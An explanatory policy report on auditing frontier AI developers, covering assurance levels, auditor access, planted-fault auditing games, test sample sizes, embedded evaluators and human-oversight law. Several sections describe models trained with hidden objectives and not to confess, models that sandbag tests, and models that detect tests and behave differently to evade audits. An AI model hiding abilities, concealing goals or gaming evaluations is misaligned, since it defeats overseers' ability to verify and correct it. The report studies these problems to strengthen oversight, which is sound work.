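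*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should focus on the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. The audited product may be the safest one, while an internal version with wider permissions goes unexamined. A small change, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can alter the risk while the model stays the same. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for instance when a user splits a harmful request across several harmless-looking chats. And a company may protect its public product well but its model weights badly, in which case anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

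Good procedures don't prove that a model is sound. A careful company can still train a model with a fault that nobody knows how to find, so auditing its practices can't replace testing the model.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much they can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor queries the model through a software interface (API) and sees only limited information about how it works. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the model's internals and the company's records, and relies less on trust.

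| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents | In three weeks of tests, the system showed no reliable ability to help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
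| 2. Moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | All models, training data and relevant staff, with monitoring over several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
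| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware and sites, examined by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Only level 1 was in use in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates its cost at $300,000 to $600,000, and acknowledges that some other fields wouldn't call such a limited check an audit. It projected that level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, at $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year and might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for situations such as a US-Chinese safety agreement, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

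Access has since improved in places. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations see material such as unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of this material goes beyond what an auditor would see at level 2. But each organisation is studying a limited question, while a level 2 audit would also cover the company's practices more broadly.

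### What access, data and computing power add

The four levels assume that deeper access leads to firmer conclusions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied three resources:

- access, from the model's final output alone, through its raw scores, to its hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output)
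- data, meaning the number of queries or replies available to the probe
- compute, meaning the size of the probe.

They tested the probes on three tasks and ran every combination of resources 64 times. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring tool would accept. In the manipulation task, it had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the last task, it had to determine whether a language model's reply was a lie.

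Each score for manipulation and lies is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The scores run from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1.

| Task | Models audited | Deeper access | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Cut it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was large enough |
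| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Lies | 4 language models | One hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, but only 0.06 with them |

A larger probe reduced the error in the fairness task by 2 to 10 points but made little difference in the other two tasks. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to measure it. In the manipulation task, the false response was chosen to look plausible, so the output alone gave the probe no useful information.

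Goyal and colleagues argue that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another, which would help if a company refused to reveal a model's internals. Their lie-detection results only partly support this. With access to one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92 using 100 replies and 0.98 using 3,000. Without access to any hidden layers, it scored 0.90 using 3,000 replies.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training, which is the situation an auditor faces when searching for an unknown form of deception. With all the data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made the result slightly worse.

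All but four of the roughly 3,150 models were tiny classifiers with five inputs. The other four were language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but their lies came from a benchmark, and the researchers had instructed the models to tell many of them. The study is good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked, but it is too different from a real frontier audit for a legislator to copy its numbers into a rule.

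### Searching for planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and three of the four teams discovered it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access failed. One game with four teams can't show whether the weights, the training data or the teams' skill explains the difference.

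In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

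The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary chat. Its best tool, which had another AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

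These results seem to conflict with those of Anthropic's game, but the agent in AuditBench never saw the training data, which may have mattered more in the game than the weights did. The agent also ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better investigator might learn more with the same tools. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop by accident.

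*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with planted biases in medical reasoning. All three methods that used the models' internals helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. The auditor did better with ordinary prompts when a model tended to put its bias into words. A law that guarantees access to a model's internals may therefore achieve little unless auditors also have the time, tools and skill to use that access.

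When an auditor finds three faults in a commercial model, nobody knows how many, if any, the auditor missed. Auditing games are valuable despite their artificial models because the faults in those models are known in advance, which makes the games one of the few ways to measure how much auditors miss.

### How many runs are enough?

An auditor who sees no violation after a few hundred tests has learned very little about a rare behaviour. Let *r* be the chance that the agent exceeds its task in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one is

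1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

An auditor needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs (*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999)). For any rare behaviour that occurs at a rate of *r* per run, the auditor needs about 3 ÷ *r* runs for the same chance.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

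If 30,000 runs produce no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about one in 10,000 under the tested conditions. A service that handles a million runs a day could still have up to about 100 violations daily. If each run cost $5, an invented but modest figure for a long task, testing one claim about one version would cost $150,000, or a quarter to a half of the cost of a level 1 audit.

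The runs also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand copies of one task reveal nothing about a behaviour that appears only in another.

The calculation fails if the model acts differently under test. If the model detects 90% of the tests and never shows the behaviour in them, the observable rate drops to one in 100,000. The auditor's 30,000 runs then have only a 26% chance of revealing the behaviour, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 runs. If the model detects every test, no number of runs is enough, because its results match those of a harmless model.

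The UK's AI Security Institute studied a related problem, in which a model hides its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five harmless.

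After training on a single correct example of the task, both deceptive models showed their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so the team couldn't tell the two kinds apart. But an auditor checking whether a model can help build a weapon needs to measure that ability, not prove that the model was hiding it. This is a strong reason to let auditors train a copy of the model, although Taylor and colleagues warn that training may work less well on models that hide abilities for their own reasons.

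Training doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work. Logs of real use are better evidence because the runs they record aren't tests.

### Updates and everyday use

An audit, like a licence, can go out of date when the system is next updated, because the auditor can't predict how the changed system will behave. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as management, repeat tests after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes.

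Some harms develop only in use. A user may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over months, or nurses may gradually stop checking an AI system's advice because it is usually right. An auditor can't reproduce either in a few weeks of testing. Tests can capture other behaviour, but Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond the tested settings. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary.

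Auditors can look for these harms after release in complaints and incident records, but by then somebody has already suffered them.

### The dispute over access

Developers give three main reasons for limiting what auditors may see. The first is to protect trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take what they learn to a rival. The second is security, because each additional person with access to the weights gives attackers someone else to bribe or hack. The third is privacy, because training data and usage logs may contain personal information. Even API access carries some risk, since outsiders have used it to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

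Most of these concerns justify controlling how auditors see the material, but not withholding it. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. AI auditors could work at the company's offices on its computers, under strict confidentiality agreements. They could also send tests to a sealed computing environment that returns only the results, which would protect personal data as well. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

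Some protections would weaken the audit. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed letting laboratory staff watch the evaluators work, and stopping an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping staff from watching, because a developer that sees the tests can prepare its next model for them. Limiting evaluators to one laboratory at a time would make it harder to compare companies, and the field has few qualified people.

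Giving auditors confidential access leaves open what the public may learn. A training method might be both a valuable secret and the reason an agent ignores its instructions. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

The findings of Goyal and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which an auditor's access depends on the claim being tested. A developer can reasonably refuse to reveal a model's internals for an audit of discrimination, because auditors can test for it with enough outputs. If the developer claims that its model doesn't deceive users or hide dangerous abilities, outputs alone are weak evidence, and an auditor who gets nothing more should report that the claim is unverified.

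A developer can usually refuse access altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for broad access to models and protection for auditors from retaliation. A law could set the minimum access for each kind of claim and let a regulator decide whether a particular secret justifies an exception.

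## Keeping auditors independent and acting on their findings

A developer that gives an auditor full access can still influence the result if it chooses the auditor, pays the fee and edits the report. The people designing an audit law therefore have five more decisions to make.

| Decision | Options | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The developer, its board, a regulator, or a random draw from an approved list | The developer replaces an auditor who criticises it |
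| Who pays | The developer directly, a pool that all developers fund, or taxpayers | The auditor softens its findings to keep the client |
| Who accredits auditors | The industry, a private standards body or the state | Incompetent auditors flock to the most lenient accreditor |
| Who may redact the report | The developer, the auditor or a regulator | Readers can't see the evidence for an unwelcome finding |
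| Who must act on a bad finding | Managers, the board, a regulator or a court | Everyone reads the report and nothing changes |

Financial auditing shows why it matters how auditors are paid. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

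### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already had to get a yearly pollution audit from an outside firm. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test an alternative on 473 factories, which they divided at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes together:

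- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from using more honest auditors.

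The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely factories' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports therefore seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them.

Random assignment and re-checks support each other, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a critical report has a 50% chance of losing an auditor a $1 million contract, an expected loss of $0.5 million. If a re-check exposes 20% of false reports, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million ($0.5 million ÷ 0.2) to make honesty the better financial choice. A small non-profit evaluator couldn't pay that. If the developer has no influence over who gets the next contract, a critical report costs the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty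 is enough. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience.

Copying the arrangement for frontier AI would be harder. Gujarat had many factories and auditors, while a random draw among four evaluators would keep sending the same ones back to the same few developers. Re-checking audits would also be harder, because an engineer can re-measure a chimney's emissions but nobody knows a model's true chance of escaping control. A regulator could partly replace the re-check by giving auditors models with planted faults, as in the auditing games, and recording how many they find. The Gujarat trial can't show how much each change contributed, so a legislature that copied only central payment couldn't count on the same results.

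### New York City's hiring audits

Published audits can be scarce when an audit law has little enforcement, as with New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants about the tool. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these summaries and notices at 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

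The other 373 employers may have been following the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer that keeps a person nominally in charge can conclude that it needs no audit. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, which makes the rule very hard to enforce.

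The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools didn't reach the right department. Applicants may not know that software assessed them, so a system that waits for their complaints will miss most violations.

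A law for frontier developers would avoid some of these problems because it would cover a handful of companies that a regulator could list in advance, and each would have to file an audit by a fixed date. The regulator would easily notice a missing report but might overlook a weak one.

### The new audit laws

Illinois's SB 315, which also sets rules for auditors, requires annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits are too infrequent to keep up with model releases, since a developer may release several models between reports. Starting in 2028 gives auditors time to hire and train staff, but it leaves more than a year of rapid development without compulsory audits.

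California has signed two laws concerning people who check AI systems. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a bill that would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit required by state law, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment makes auditors easier to identify and discipline, but it doesn't prove that they can find a hidden fault in a model.

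SB 813 began the same year as a plan for private bodies approved by the attorney general to certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with emergency powers, would also use private verification organisations at the federal level. News of a rewrite came in November 2026, so its provisions may change.

Private verifiers could compete to develop better tests, and they can hire specialists faster than a government can. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may also compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. State approval of verifiers prevents such leniency only if the state re-checks their work and withdraws approval from those that do it badly. The Gujarat auditors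 were private too, so a legislature could use private verifiers without letting developers choose them.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators worked on these laws, companies began to set their own terms for outside evaluation. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access an employee has. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

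Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend on whether a company monitors all its internal systems and how its staff respond to warnings. Apollo hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had an interest in concluding that they are necessary, but the lack of outside evidence about internal deployment supports that conclusion.

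On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first partner would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. The two companies also have other business together. In December 2025, they announced a joint group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff.

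On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have:

- no owner or governor from a frontier AI company, no other significant business with the company they assess, and no payment that depends on the findings
- colleagues from several other organisations, each free to report disagreements
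- control of their own reports, with direct contact with the company's board and only limited, temporary redactions
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report
- the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and others.

The Accenture arrangement is difficult to reconcile with the condition about other business.

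The letter welcomed support for embedded evaluation from several executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to. Google's signature and Hassabis's support therefore don't establish what an evaluator could examine at Google.

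The companies then negotiated the details in private. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

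A week later Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that the company is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the next level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is at the highest level. An "independent evaluator" may therefore need Anthropic's permission to criticise the company in public, depending on its level of access.

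On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's controls, whether they do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail.

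| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Material | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
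| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

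### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. OpenAI must approve Transluce's team members and decides on any request for more material. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots.

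*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms, which also set strict rules on quoting staff. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours but give it some control over evidence that tests alone can't provide. Employees may also hesitate to speak because OpenAI had recently dismissed researchers who said their contact with evaluators was the reason, which the company disputes.

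METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within agreed limits. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. Goodfire's work could still make the models safer, though it does little to inform the public.

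OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its main safety claims. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the details aren't settled.

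OpenAI's defence is reasonable for a pilot, and access to unreleased models and training records is much more than most outside evaluators have had. But the agreements don't meet the September pledge. The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the managers. Transluce can also complain to the committee directly. It accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves it dependent on other donors and customers.

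### METR's redacted report

Redaction can affect a published assessment even when the evaluator reaches its own conclusions, as an earlier project at Anthropic shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was separate from the embedded programme. Its researchers had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

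Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than undisclosed redaction because readers know how much is missing. But they still can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

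Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what had caused the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against full publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to a public authority that can keep it confidential.

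A British House of Commons committee asked about the missing material. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply either the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal left Anthropic to decide whether anyone in Parliament could see the material, although the committee isn't a security agency and its members might have leaked it.

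In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Under a voluntary arrangement, Anthropic could consider the criticism and carry on, whereas a regulator with the unredacted evidence could have decided who was right and what should happen next.

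### Government examiners or private verifiers

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and they work for an authority that can order changes. American national banks pay for their own supervision, but through compulsory fees to the regulator. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, while six people will struggle even to read what a frontier company produces.

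Bank examiners can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Public employment and legal powers made the examiners independent but did not ensure that they acted on their findings in time.

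Government examiners for frontier AI would face the same shortage of specialists as a licensing authority. A government could also use its access to punish a company it dislikes. Private evaluators already have some of the necessary skills and can publish criticism that an agency might classify. But unless a law guarantees their access, the developer can end it at any time.

A mixed arrangement would use private evaluators for the technical work and a public authority for everything that requires independence. The authority would accredit evaluators, assign them, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of their work. It would also read the unredacted reports and rule on disputed redactions. When an evaluator reported a serious fault, the developer would have a fixed number of days to correct it or contest the finding. If the developer did neither, the authority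 could order it to stop using the model.

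## Assigning people to oversee AI decisions and AI agents

Even an embedded evaluator sees only a small part of what an AI system does. Many laws therefore require a person to watch the system and to correct or stop it. For example, a loan officer who must accept or overturn 200 AI recommendations a day has 2.4 minutes per applicant if she works eight hours without breaks. Her review benefits applicants only if she can tell the system's mistakes from its correct answers.

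### What the AI Act requires

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring. It places the main duty on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, which may not be the developer of the underlying model. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

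According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Duty | What it could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the system has seen few self-employed applicants |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may come to accept recommendations without checking them |
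| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve a loan that the system would refuse |
| (e) Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | She can suspend it when every applicant from one town gets the same score |

An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings can lead to someone being detained.

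The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart can name the overseer without showing whether that person has time to do the job.

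Effective oversight is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess it. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but checking whether the overseer would press it at the right moment requires studying the overseer.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the provider has the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls some of its causes, including motivation and working conditions. A breach would also be hard to prove. To show that a loan officer relied on the system too much, a regulator would need to know the right answer in the cases she approved, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Awareness is also a weak goal, because a person can know about a bias and still have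 it.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

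The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that a literal reading exempts any decision that has a nominal reviewer. A bank could then avoid the restriction by paying someone to click "accept". Data protection authorities reject that reading and say the human involvement must be meaningful.

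Courts have closed some of the gap. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that humans had played little more than a symbolic role when Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts. The same issue would arise under a ban on dismissal by software alone. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Companies therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

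In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest against the person's. Such an explanation lets a person contest a decision that the reviewer missed, but only after the refusal, and many people lack the time or knowledge to do so.

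Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal to stop framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

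### Four conditions and a checklist

Neither law defines effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, start from the aim of reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that managers always ignore, gives her none.
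- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response. She doesn't need to understand every detail of the model.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might meet the other conditions and use them to do harm.

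How much of each of the four is enough depends on the setting. An admissions officer may only need to be able to override a recommendation, while someone working beside a factory robot needs to be able to stop it within a second.

Measured against these conditions, Article 14 has some gaps. Duties (d) and (e) give the overseer power, and (a) and (c) give her knowledge, but nothing in the list directly concerns her intentions. The list also covers the system's output but doesn't mention its input. A loan officer who can interpret a score perfectly will still miss the error if someone left a zero off the applicant's income. Automation bias is the only psychological problem the article names, though an overseer may have many others.

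Sterz and colleagues also list working conditions that help or hinder oversight. A deployer could turn these into a checklist to complete before the system goes live.

| Item | What the deployer should provide | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The overseer can overturn an output or stop the system without asking a manager | Count how often managers reverse her decisions, and why |
| Time | A limit on cases per day, based on how long a careful review takes | Compare the logged time per case with that figure |
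| Training | Practice on real mistakes made by this system | Give her cases whose correct answers are already known |
| Incentives | No penalty for a justified override, and no conflicting targets | Compare the paperwork and pay consequences of accepting and overriding |

A loan officer who must write a report when she overrides the system, but not when she accepts its advice, has an incentive to accept it. Abolishing the reports would remove a useful check on careless overrides, so a bank could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision. Conflicting roles also weaken oversight. A recruiter who must fill posts with the best-scoring candidates isn't well placed to question whether the scores are fair.

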